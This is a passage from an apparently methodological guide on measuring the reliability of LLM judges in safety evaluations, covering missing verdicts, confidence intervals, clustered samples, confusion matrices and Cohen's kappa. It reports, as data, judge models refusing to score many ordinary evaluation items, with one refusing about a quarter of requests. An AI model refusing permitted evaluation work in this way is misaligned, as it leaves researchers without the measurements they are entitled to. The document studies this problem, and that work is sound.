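Fanar refused the most responses from the two chatbots with the most violations. Exclusion would therefore flatter those two chatbots the most.

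*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan et al., 2026) reports a milder version of the problem. The researchers trained small models to coach dental hygiene students, then had five judges score 1,200 responses on seven measures, for an expected 8,400 scores per judge. Gemma-4-31B-it left out 137 scores, Qwen3.8-27B left out 54 and Granite-4.2-30B left out 7. The two commercial judges left out none. When the researchers reran the missing items, the same scores were missing again.

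Gemma's 137 missing scores are only 1.6% of its total, but 107 of them are for correctness and completeness, and scores are missing more often for longer prompts. Some scores may be missing at random, since the researchers can measure prompt length. But the quality of the response also seems to matter. Gemma gave no completeness score for 14% (5 of 35) of the responses that ran until they hit a length limit, mostly with repeated or irrelevant text, compared with 4% of all responses. The sample is small and these responses are also long, so the data can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

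DeShong and colleagues restricted their later comparisons to the responses that all five judges had scored, and they state that the results describe only those responses. With so few scores missing, this probably made little difference to most of their findings, but it could matter for the closest ones. Gemma's average correctness scores for the two coaching models differed by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an average with 5% of its scores missing can be off by as much as 0.05.

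### Refusals, unreadable replies and empty labels

A judge can fail in more than one way on the same task, and different failures may call for different rules. In one *JudgeSense* task, judges chose the more relevant of two medical passages about COVID-19. Out of 1,000 requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting the refusals as format failures would give a failure rate of 42%, but the rate was 22% among the 751 requests that it didn't refuse. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5% of requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

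*JudgeSense* leaves refusals out of its consistency score, but it counts a malformed reply as a disagreement because the judge finished its reply. Rewording the instructions can cause a refusal, so leaving out refusals also removes some of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

The researchers therefore made three further checks. First, they did a deliberately punitive recount that treated every refusal as a disagreement. Second, they compared the three Claude judges on only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimates moved by less than 0.01, so selective refusals did not explain the differences between these judges, even though one had refused a quarter of the requests. Third, they calculated worst-case bounds of 0.486 and 0.746 for Sonnet's consistency on this task.

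Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, recoded unscorable items instead. They asked five open models dangerous questions, sometimes supplying documents that contained the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each response conveyed the harmful information. It returned an empty label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as "false", meaning not harmful information conveyed.

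Counting empty labels as "false" can only make the tested models look safer or leave their scores unchanged. If the judge returned empty labels because some responses were too dangerous to process, "false" would be wrong for many of them. The paper doesn't explain the empty labels, so this is only a possibility.

The study's main finding would hold under almost any other treatment of the empty labels. For example, when the researchers supplied a document with the answer, Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of conveying the harmful information rose from 16% to 83%. But a different treatment could change the order of models with close scores. With the answer supplied, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.3% and Phi-4 scored 41.0%, a gap of one response out of 346. On average, there were about 17 empty labels per model in each test condition, more than enough to reverse that order.

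A separate judge sorted 4,065 refusals by reason and returned empty labels for 4% of them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these as "other". This is close to keeping a third class, but "other" was already a valid answer, so readers cannot tell a judge failure from a refusal with an unusual reason.

### Coverage and comparisons on common items

The easiest remedy is to publish coverage for each evaluated model and each category of item, because an overall figure can hide low coverage in one of them. In the DrugClaw study, coverage was 85% overall but 50% for graph mode. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest checking whether abstentions correlate with difficulty, the type of criterion, the prompt or the judge. They add that a change in the abstention rate over time is often the first visible sign that a prompt has become unstable or that the items have changed.

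If two chatbots answered the same prompts, a team can restrict the comparison to prompts for which both responses received a verdict. Suppose the rival chatbot answered the same 1,000 prompts as the chatbot in the running example, and 900 of them have verdicts for both. If 145 of the rival's 190 flagged responses are among those 900, its flag rate on them is 16%, compared with 20% for the chatbot in the running example, so the rival is ahead.

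The rival's other 45 flagged responses were to the 100 prompts on which the first chatbot has no verdict. The judge therefore flagged the rival on 45% of those prompts, against 16% of the rest, which suggests that the missing prompts were the dangerous ones. Comparing the chatbots only on prompts where both have verdicts is fair to both, but it leaves out the prompts where failures are most likely.

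Filling the gaps with verdicts from a second judge works badly if the two judges differ in strictness. In the human rights study, the ChatGPT judge flagged 37% of all responses, while Fanar, given the same simple prompt, flagged 7% of those it judged. If a team used ChatGPT only for the responses that Fanar refused, a chatbot's score would depend partly on how often its responses triggered Fanar's filter. Having the second judge score every response would be better.

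### Labelling a sample of the missing items

The most direct remedy is for people to label some of the unscorable items. In the running example, suppose the team draws 50 of the 100 unscorable items at random and people find 30 of them unsafe. The best guess is that 60 of the 100 are unsafe, so the chatbot's estimated rate of unsafe responses becomes (180 + 60) / 1,000, or 24%.

A rate of 60% is plausible even though the judge flagged only 20% of the responses it scored. Of the 1,178 responses that Fanar refused to score, 692 (59%) were misaligned according to the human labels.

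Chance variation in the sample has little effect on the estimate. Because the unscorable items are a tenth of the total, an error of ten percentage points in the 60% moves the final figure by only one point. The team also now knows that at least 30 of the missing responses are unsafe and at least 20 are safe, so the worst-case bounds narrow from 18–28% to 21–26%. The rival's 19% is now outside them. If the judge's existing verdicts are right, the 50 human labels settle the ranking, which the 1,900 verdicts alone could not do.

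The draw has to cover every reason for failure. The 100 items consist of 60 unreadable replies, 30 refusals and 10 abstentions. If the team labelled only the unreadable replies, it could miss most of the unsafe responses. Sometimes people won't be able to decide either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's table, people declined on half of the items that the judge couldn't assess. The team should leave such items undecided, which widens the bounds.

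### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A common objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to guide decisions. A range of 18% to 28% is awkward to report as a main result, and both ends are unlikely because they assume that the 100 missing responses were all safe or all unsafe.

The objection has some force, but the bounds are wide because data are missing, not because of the method. If a judge fails on 1% of items, the bounds are only one percentage point apart, so the reader loses little precision. Wide bounds can also settle a question, as they did for linear mode and GPT-5. *JudgeSense* prefers showing Sonnet's bounds, which were 0.26 apart, to relying on "an assumption nobody can check".

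A team that finds the bounds too wide can narrow them by stating an assumption. If a content filter caused most of the failures, the missing responses are plausibly unsafe at least as often as the scored ones. Assuming this raises the lower bound from 18% to 20%. If the team also assumes that the missing responses are unsafe at most three times as often as the scored ones, the upper bound falls from 28% to 24%. The team can reasonably put the narrower estimate in the headline as long as the worst-case bounds appear beside it, so that readers who doubt either assumption can use the wider range.

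Sometimes the bounds are so wide that they rule out almost nothing. Fanar judged 553 of Grok's 983 responses and flagged 63 of them. Excluding the unscored responses gives a misalignment rate of 11%, while the worst-case bounds run from 6% to 50%. The experts' figure was 48%. A team without human labels would have been right to consider those bounds useless and switch judges. The other three judges scored nearly every response.

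## The sample size behind each figure

A figure can be too imprecise to use if it comes from only a few responses, even when the judge scores every response. The *support* of a figure is the number of items in its denominator. In the running example, the team attempted 1,000 responses, but none of its main figures has a support of 1,000. The 20% flagged as unsafe is 180 out of 900. The *false positive rate*, the share of safe responses the judge wrongly flagged, is 15 out of the 245 responses that people labelled safe, or 6%. The *false negative rate*, the share of unsafe responses the judge missed, is 10 out of the 55 that people labelled unsafe, or 18%. A reader who sees only "n = 1,000" won't know that the 18% comes from 55 responses.

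*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write bug-finding software, shows how much the denominators matter. Its researchers compared a judge, Claude Opus 5, with the majority vote of three people on six sets of 100 items, and published all four counts for each set. In two of the sets, the judge made three false positives and two false negatives:

| | One set | Another set |
|---|---|---|
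| Judge agrees with people | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Positive items, by human label | 23 | 78 |
| False negative rate | 2/23 = 9% | 2/78 = 3% |
| False positive rate | 3/77 = 4% | 3/22 = 14% |

A report of "95% agreement, n = 100" would make these two results look identical.

Breaking results down by category further shrinks the sample behind each figure. If the chatbot's responses covered ten kinds of harm equally, the team would have 90 scored responses for each kind, but only five or six human-labelled unsafe responses to check the judge against.

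### Intervals for a single rate

Suppose the judge catches all five unsafe responses of one kind. Its measured detection rate is 100%, but a judge that catches only 60% of such responses would also catch all five about one time in thirteen. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. If a team drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

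The *Wilson interval* works well for small samples. For *x* items out of *n*, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The formula centres the interval slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate, and the shift is larger for smaller samples. When *x* equals *n*, the lower end simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For five out of five, this is 5/8.84, so the true detection rate could be as low as 57%.

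For the false negative rate, *p* is 0.182 and *n* is 55. The centre is then 0.203 and the half-width 0.101, which gives an interval of about 10% to 30%.

| Figure | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 180/900 | 20% | 18% to 23% |
| False positive rate | 15/245 | 6% | 4% to 10% |
| False negative rate | 10/55 | 18% | 10% to 30% |

The team therefore doesn't know whether its judge misses one unsafe response in ten or three in ten. These intervals account only for chance in which responses the team sampled, not for errors in the human labels. The first row covers only the judge's flag rate, so an interval for the rate corrected for the judge's errors has to combine the uncertainty in all three rows.

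### Why the usual error bars fail on small samples

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to publish a standard error and the number of questions beside every score. For yes-or-no scores, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of a large enough sample approximately follows a normal distribution.

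Miller also showed that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. A one-point difference, like the one between the two chatbots' 20% and 19% in the previous section, would take nine times as many.

The normal approximation breaks down when samples are small. For five out of five, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval has no width and implies that the judge certainly catches everything. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models whose true accuracy they knew, generated tens of thousands of test results with 3 to 100 questions each, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, "95%" normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were also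 too narrow. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well at every sample size.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is fine when the sample is large enough, but they deliberately don't give a cutoff. They argue that it's hard to know in advance what counts as large enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples.

For many figures, the choice of interval makes little difference. The normal interval for the running example's false negative rate is 8% to 28%, and using it instead would be very unlikely to change a decision. The choice matters much more for rates near 0% or 100% and for very small groups, both of which are common when teams check a judge category by category.

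Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated this kind of test for samples of 15 to 100 items. He also recommends Wilson intervals for single proportions and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. But he disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same yes-or-no questions. For that comparison, the older Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case performance than their Bayesian method, which also got worse above roughly 125 items.

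### When the judge makes no errors

Suppose people label 50 responses as safe and the judge flags none of them. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* safe responses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Zero errors out of 50 is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%. (The Wilson interval goes up to 7%, because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side.) To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 safe responses with no false positives.

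Arawjo remarks that 100% agreement between a judge and people on 30 items "raises more questions than it answers". The true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. If only five of the 30 items were unsafe, the judge could still be missing 43% of unsafe responses.

### Rare positives and the labelling budget

Before labelling, a team can estimate how many items it needs. To measure a rate of about *p* to within *d* on either side, it needs roughly

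*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Measuring a false negative rate near 18% to within five points takes 229 unsafe responses. People labelled 55 of the 300 sampled responses as unsafe, so finding 229 would take labelling about 1,250 randomly sampled responses. Measuring the false positive rate to within five points takes only 89 safe responses, or about 110 randomly sampled ones. The false negative rate takes more labels mostly because unsafe responses are rarer, and partly because a rate near 18% varies more from sample to sample than one near 6%.

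The team has only 900 scored responses, so it would have to generate more to get 1,250 labels. That is worthwhile if it wants to know how the judge will do on future responses from the same chatbot. If it only cares about the judge's misses among these 900, it needs fewer labels, because each label leaves fewer responses unchecked. The 900 contain an estimated 165 unsafe responses. Labeling roughly 525 responses should find about 96 of them, which is enough for a five-point margin.

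Random labelling quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Its judge flagged 7.5% of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses and 0.63% of Gemma 3n E4B's as unsafe. If these were the true rates, finding 229 unsafe responses would mean labelling about 3,050 randomly chosen responses for Qwen and about 36,000 for Gemma.

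A team can use fewer labels if it samples more heavily where it expects failures. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge on 200 responses, 100 from each model, which one author labeled without seeing the judge's labels. The published figures imply that the author labeled 96 of these as failures and that the judge missed 23 of them, a false negative rate of 24% (interval 17% to 33%). These 200 labels gave a more precise figure than the 300 in the running example.

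But the judge had flagged 90 of the 200 responses, and a random draw of 100 per model would have contained about eight flagged responses, so the sample was probably not random. If it favoured flagged responses, the 24% is too low as an estimate for all responses, because every failure the judge missed is among the unflagged ones. A team that samples this way should record how likely each response was to be selected, so that it can weight the results.

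### Categories with too few labels

The AIRBench prompts have 314 category identifiers, so a check of 200 responses averages less than one response per category. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that most categories have too few examples for reliable figures of their own. They use the judge only to separate failures from non-failures, which have 96 and 104 examples.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) has a more detailed table. Korn tested question-answering systems after planting a false document among the sources they search, and had a judge sort their responses into seven categories. The judge agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 responses, but the categories differ greatly in size. The table below covers three of them, with added Wilson intervals and counts calculated from Korn's figures. *Precision* is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, and *recall*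 is the share of actual positives that it finds, or 1 minus the false negative rate.

| Category | Precision | 95% interval | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently incorrect | 55/61 = 0.902 | 80% to 95% | 55/57 = 0.965 | 88% to 99% |
| Correct, and flags the conflict | 16/33 = 0.485 | 33% to 65% | 16/16 = 1.000 | 81% to 100% |
| Incorrect but uncertain | 2/2 = 1.000 | 34% to 100% | 2/3 = 0.667 | 21% to 94% |

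The last category has perfect precision and a listed support of 3. Korn's table, like most of its kind, defines support as the number of human labels in the category, which is the denominator of recall. The denominator of precision is the number of times the judge chose the category, which here was 2.

The middle row affects one of the study's findings. Because the judge's precision was about 48.5%, Korn treats the systems' measured detection rates for the false document as upper bounds and estimates that the true rates are roughly half as high. But that precision was calculated from only 33 verdicts, so the true rates could be anywhere from a third to two thirds of the measured ones.

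Some categories have no positive labels, so recall is undefined because its denominator is zero. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the counts for these categories and marking undefined statistics "NA". Dropping the category would hide that nobody tested the judge on it, and entering a zero would make it look as if the judge had missed every positive.

### Repeated runs and related prompts

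All the intervals above assume that items are independent. Suppose another team gives a chatbot 200 prompts five times each, for a total of 1,000 responses. A prompt that produces an unsafe response once is more likely to do so again, so the team learns less from a second response to the same prompt than from a response to a new one.

The *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if a prompt always gets the same verdict. With *m* runs per prompt, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the *design effect*:

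design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 1,000 responses provide about as much information as 1,000/3, or 333, independent ones. If 20% are unsafe, the margin of error is about 4.3 points. Treating all 1,000 as independent would understate it as 2.5 points.

Each additional run per prompt adds less to the effective sample. Ten runs per prompt would raise it only to 364, and no number of runs could raise it above 400. Asking 1,000 different prompts once each would require as many responses as the original five runs and give an effective sample of 1,000. In Miller's example of the same effect, question difficulty is spread evenly. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

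Different prompts can also be related, for example when several questions concern the same passage of text. Miller handles this with a *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same group, so the error grows if scores within a group tend to be positively correlated. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error for Anthropic models' scores was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 under the assumption of independence. This is a design effect of about 9, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, the clustered error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 under independence. Miller therefore recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

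Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they were also too small on small test sets. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a model on maths problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

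The correlation was about 0.74 between problems from the same template, but only about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software repository. In the coding case, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones. The 0.5 in the example above is therefore not a safe default. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from a pilot or from earlier results on the same benchmark, because a test with only one or two groups contains almost no information about how much groups differ.

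Validation sets can be clustered too. Korn's 384 responses came from at most 41 questions, each asked under up to 12 conditions. If the judge's errors on the same question had a correlation of just 0.1, the 384 labels would give only as much information as about 210 independent labels, and the intervals in the table above would be too narrow. The same problem arises when a judge scores several criteria for each response, since one misreading can cause several wrong verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that bootstrap intervals in that case resample whole responses, not individual verdicts.

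Repeated runs are still the right choice for finding which prompts are dangerous. Broadwater and Broadwater ran each of their prompts five times, and then 150 times in a separate test. Qwen's overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the five-run test, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the 150-run test. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, but five runs of a single prompt without an unsafe response are compatible with an unsafe-response rate as high as 45% for that prompt.

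### How many human reviews a judge needs

Two recent papers give much smaller labelling budgets than the 1,250 above. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that researchers rarely justify the size of their validation sets and proposes a way to calculate it. In her design, the judge rates all *N* items, people rate a random *n* of them, and a statistical estimate combines both. The result is as precise as

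*n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels alone, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. Arawjo uses the same formula. With a ρ² of 0.70, Kim calculates that 65 human labels and 2,000 judge ratings are as good as 200 human labels. More judge ratings can't reduce the 65 below 60, because the judge's ratings don't fully predict what people would say.

The calculation requires an estimate of ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot. If the team plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, its 65 labels are equivalent to about 126, not the planned 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. Arawjo gives a simpler rule, which is to collect at least 30 human labels for each model or condition and to use no statistics with fewer than 15.

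These budgets are for estimating an average, such as the share of responses that people would call unsafe. They are too small for measuring how often the judge misses unsafe responses. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.54, so the 300 human labels and 900 verdicts together give about the same precision as 467 human labels for estimating the unsafe rate. The false negative rate still comes from 55 responses, so its interval remains 10% to 30%.

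With Kim's 65 labels and the same share of unsafe responses, the team would have about 12 unsafe ones. If the judge missed two of them, the interval for its false negative rate would run from 5% to 45%. With Arawjo's 30 labels, the team would have only five or six unsafe responses. A team that wants to publish the judge's false negative rate should therefore decide how many unsafe responses it needs, then work out how many labels it will take to find them.

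## The confusion matrix and the rates taken from it

The judge's two error rates have different denominators because they are shares of different groups of responses. A *confusion matrix* shows these groups by setting the judge's verdicts against the human labels:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 45 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 55 |
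| People: safe | 15 false positives (FP) | 230 true negatives (TN) | 245 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The team could divide the judge's ten misses by 55, 240 or 300. The resulting rates measure different things, so a reader needs to know the denominator of each one.

| Rate | Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Responses that people call safe | FP / (FP + TN) = 15/245 | 6.1% |
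| False negative rate | Responses that people call unsafe | FN / (FN + TP) = 10/55 | 18.2% |
| Precision | Responses that the judge flags | TP / (TP + FP) = 45/60 | 75% |
| False omission rate | Responses that the judge passes | FN / (FN + TN) = 10/240 | 4.2% |
| Agreement, or accuracy | All labelled responses | (TP + TN) / N = 275/300 | 91.7% |

*Sensitivity*, also called *recall* or the *true positive rate*, is 82% here and equals 1 minus the false negative rate. *Specificity*, also called the *true negative rate*, is 94% and equals 1 minus the false positive rate. Medical papers call precision the *positive predictive value*, and they call 1 minus the false omission rate the *negative predictive value*.

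A reviewer who reads every flagged response will care most about precision, since one flag in four is a false alarm. A company that releases every unflagged response unchecked should look at the false omission rate, since one in 24 of those responses is unsafe. The false positive and false negative rates describe how the judge treats safe and unsafe responses separately, so they are the natural figures for predicting how it will do on another chatbot.

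### Naming the positive class

If the team had made "safe" the positive class, the same 300 responses would give a false positive rate of 18.2% and a false negative rate of 6.1%. If a report gives both rates without naming the positive class, readers can't tell whether the judge misses 18% of unsafe responses or wrongly flags 18% of safe ones.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that swapping the classes turns precision into the negative predictive value. With the judge's verdicts unchanged, precision in the running example would rise from 75% to 230/240, or 96%. The *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), would rise from 0.78 to 0.95.

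### Errors divided by the wrong total

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three chatbots with harmful requests in English and Hausa. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and two experts labelled 270 of them to check its judgments. The judge matched the human labels on 234. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, and says the judge "misses 1 in 10 violations".

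The reported 3.7% and 9.6% have the wrong denominator. According to the paper, the judge overlooked harm in 26 of the 36 disagreements, which leaves ten false positives. Those ten are 3.7% of all 270 labelled responses, and the 26 are 9.6%.

The published precision of 94.4% makes it possible to recalculate the rates. If ten flags were wrong and 94.4% were right, there were about 169 true positives. The other 65 matches were then true negatives:

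| Recalculated from the published figures | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | about 169 | 26 | about 195 |
| People: safe | 10 | about 65 | about 75 |

The false negative rate is therefore about 26/195 and the false positive rate about 10/75, both 13.3%. (Rounding in the precision figure could move either rate by a few tenths of a point.) The judge made both errors at about the same rate, although the published figures suggest that it was much more likely to miss a violation than to raise a false alarm. It had more misses only because the sample contained more unsafe responses than safe ones.

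Dividing the errors in each class by all items, rather than by the items in that class, multiplies the error rate by the class's share of all items, so the rate for the rarer class shrinks most. Only 28% of these responses were safe, so the published false positive rate is 28% of the recalculated one.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *SARSteer*, with less serious consequences. They developed a safety method for models that take audio input and had people check 500 of their judge's verdicts. They give the false negative rate as "only 3/500", or 0.6%. But people labelled only 186 of the responses unsafe, so the rate is 3/186, or 1.6%. The false positive rate is 43/314, or 13.7%. The judge still misses few unsafe responses, and readers can correct the rate because the paper includes all four counts.

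Ratios of error counts are misleading for a similar reason. In Lin and colleagues' audio study, the judge made about fourteen false positives for every false negative. In Raad and colleagues' study, the Fanar judge of human rights answers made about fourteen false negatives for every false positive with one of the simpler prompts. Although these ratios are about the same size, the judges' false positive and false negative rates differ by a factor of about 8.5 in the audio study and about 60 for Fanar. Fanar missed 68% of the misaligned responses that it judged, and a ratio of fourteen to one implies only about 20 false positives among the 1,772 aligned ones, or 1%.

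Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, avoid these problems by printing whole matrices. They studied whether AI office assistants become less safe as they accumulate memories of earlier tasks. A human annotator checked the judge on 855 pairs of responses, each pair consisting of one response written with memory and one without. For the responses written with memory, the matrix is:

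| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: unsafe | 175 | 2 | 177 |
| Human: safe | 112 | 566 | 678 |
| Total | 287 | 568 | 855 |

The false negative rate is 2/177, or 1.1%, and the false positive rate is 112/678, or 16.5%. Precision is 61%, so about two in five flags are wrong.

### The net error in a judged rate

The matrix also shows how far the judge's errors move the published percentage. The judged rate is (TP + FP)/N and the true rate is (TP + FN)/N. Subtracting the true rate from the judged rate cancels the true positives and leaves

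net error = (FP − FN) / N

In the memory study, the net error is (112 − 2)/855, or 12.9 percentage points. The judge flagged 33.6% of the responses, while the annotator found 20.7% unsafe. In the running example, the net error is (15 − 10)/300, or 1.7 points, the gap between 20% and 18.3%.

The total number of items is the right denominator here, so the two percentages that Said and Sani published are useful. Their difference, 3.7 minus 9.6, is −5.9, so their judge understated the unsafe rate in the labelled sample by 5.9 percentage points.

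A small net error doesn't imply a good judge, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also break their results down by type of violation. For "appropriateness", which covers problems such as an unprofessional tone, the judge flagged 15 responses and the annotator 16. The two rates were almost equal, but the judge missed four of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged three other responses. A team that used this judge to count appropriateness violations would get a good total, but it couldn't rely on the judge to find the individual cases. For confidentiality, the errors didn't cancel. The judge made 95 false positives and one false negative, so it flagged 156 responses where the annotator flagged 62.

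The net error also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If *p* is the true rate,

net error = false positive rate × (1 − *p*) − false negative rate × *p*

With the running example's error rates, this is zero when *p* is about 25%. The judge overstates the unsafe rate of a chatbot below that level and understates the rate of one above it. Lee and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with "correct" as the positive class. Their example judge overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is higher.

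A judge like this makes chatbots look more alike than they are. If the true unsafe rates of two chatbots are 10% and 40%, the running example's judge would on average report about 14% and 36%. The 30-point difference shrinks to about 23 points, or 76% of its real size. That fraction is *Youden's J*, 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

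### What agreement hides

Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are unsafe. A judge that never flags anything agrees with people on the other 980, so its agreement is 98% even though it misses every unsafe response. A second judge catches all 20 but also flags 20 safe responses, so its agreement is also 98%. The published unsafe rate would be 0% with the first judge and 4% with the second, while the true rate is 2%.

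In the appropriateness figures above, for example, the judge agreed with the annotator on 99.2% of responses but missed a quarter of the violations. Only 16 of the 855 responses had a violation of this type, so a judge that never flagged one would have agreed with the annotator on 98.1%.

A judge can agree with the annotator on most items and still double the rate that a study sets out to measure. For office assistants, Al-Tawaha and colleagues mainly measure the share of *memory-induced* violations, where the response written with memory is unsafe, the matching response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to memory. The main text reports about 91% agreement on this label. The matrix in the appendix has 81 true positives, 80 false positives, no false negatives and 694 true negatives. The automated procedure therefore found 161 memory-induced violations, while the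 annotator found 81.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern of errors. Fourteen models judged whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. The paper treats "valid" as the positive class, but if "invalid" is the positive class, these models have a false positive rate under 4% and a false negative rate over 75%.

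Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these judges could still look accurate. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would agree with people about 91% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. It would agree with people about 82% of the time, so a team that chose its judge by agreement would reject it.

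### Choosing between two judges

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, or equivalently by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. One of their examples compares two real judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20/83 = 24% | 36/83 = 43% |
| False positive rate | 133/917 = 15% | 69/917 = 8% |
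| Agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Judged rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Judge B scores higher on both agreement and F1, but Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is better because it preserves 61% of a true difference between two evaluated models, while Judge B preserves 49%. They also ran 100,000 simulations, choosing a judge by its score on each metric. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the judge that ranked models best in 75% of simulations, compared with 68% for agreement and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had error rates between 0% and 100%, so many were far worse than any judge a team would consider.

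In the example with real judges, the case for Judge A is weaker than its J suggests. Judge A flags more responses, so its judged rate also varies more by chance. For chatbots with violation rates near 8%, the difference it reports between two chatbots is about 25% larger than Judge B's, but the random error is about 24% larger too, so with equal numbers of responses the two judges would be about equally good at telling the chatbots apart. Judge B's raw percentage is also much closer to the truth. Judge B is therefore the better choice for a team that plans to publish the raw rate, while Judge A is better for one that needs to find individual violations.

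### Cohen's kappa

The formula for Cohen's kappa (κ), the measure of agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is what the judge and the people would reach if each kept their own overall share of "unsafe" labels but assigned them independently. In the running example, both would say "unsafe" 0.183 × 0.2 of the time and "safe" 0.817 × 0.8 of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.69. Kappa is then (0.917 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69), or 0.73. A judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, which is a clear improvement on calling it 98% accurate.

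Kappa has a well-known problem with lopsided data. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare invented tables such as these:

| Both say yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the last row, both raters say "yes" 95% of the time, so chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, slightly more than they achieved. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. Shankar and Bangdiwala regard it as a defect and recommend the B-statistic instead, which is 0.895 for that row.

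Kappa's value for that row seems more useful for checking a judge. If A is the human, B is the judge and "no" means unsafe, the judge missed all five unsafe responses and flagged five safe ones, which a score near 0.9 would hide.

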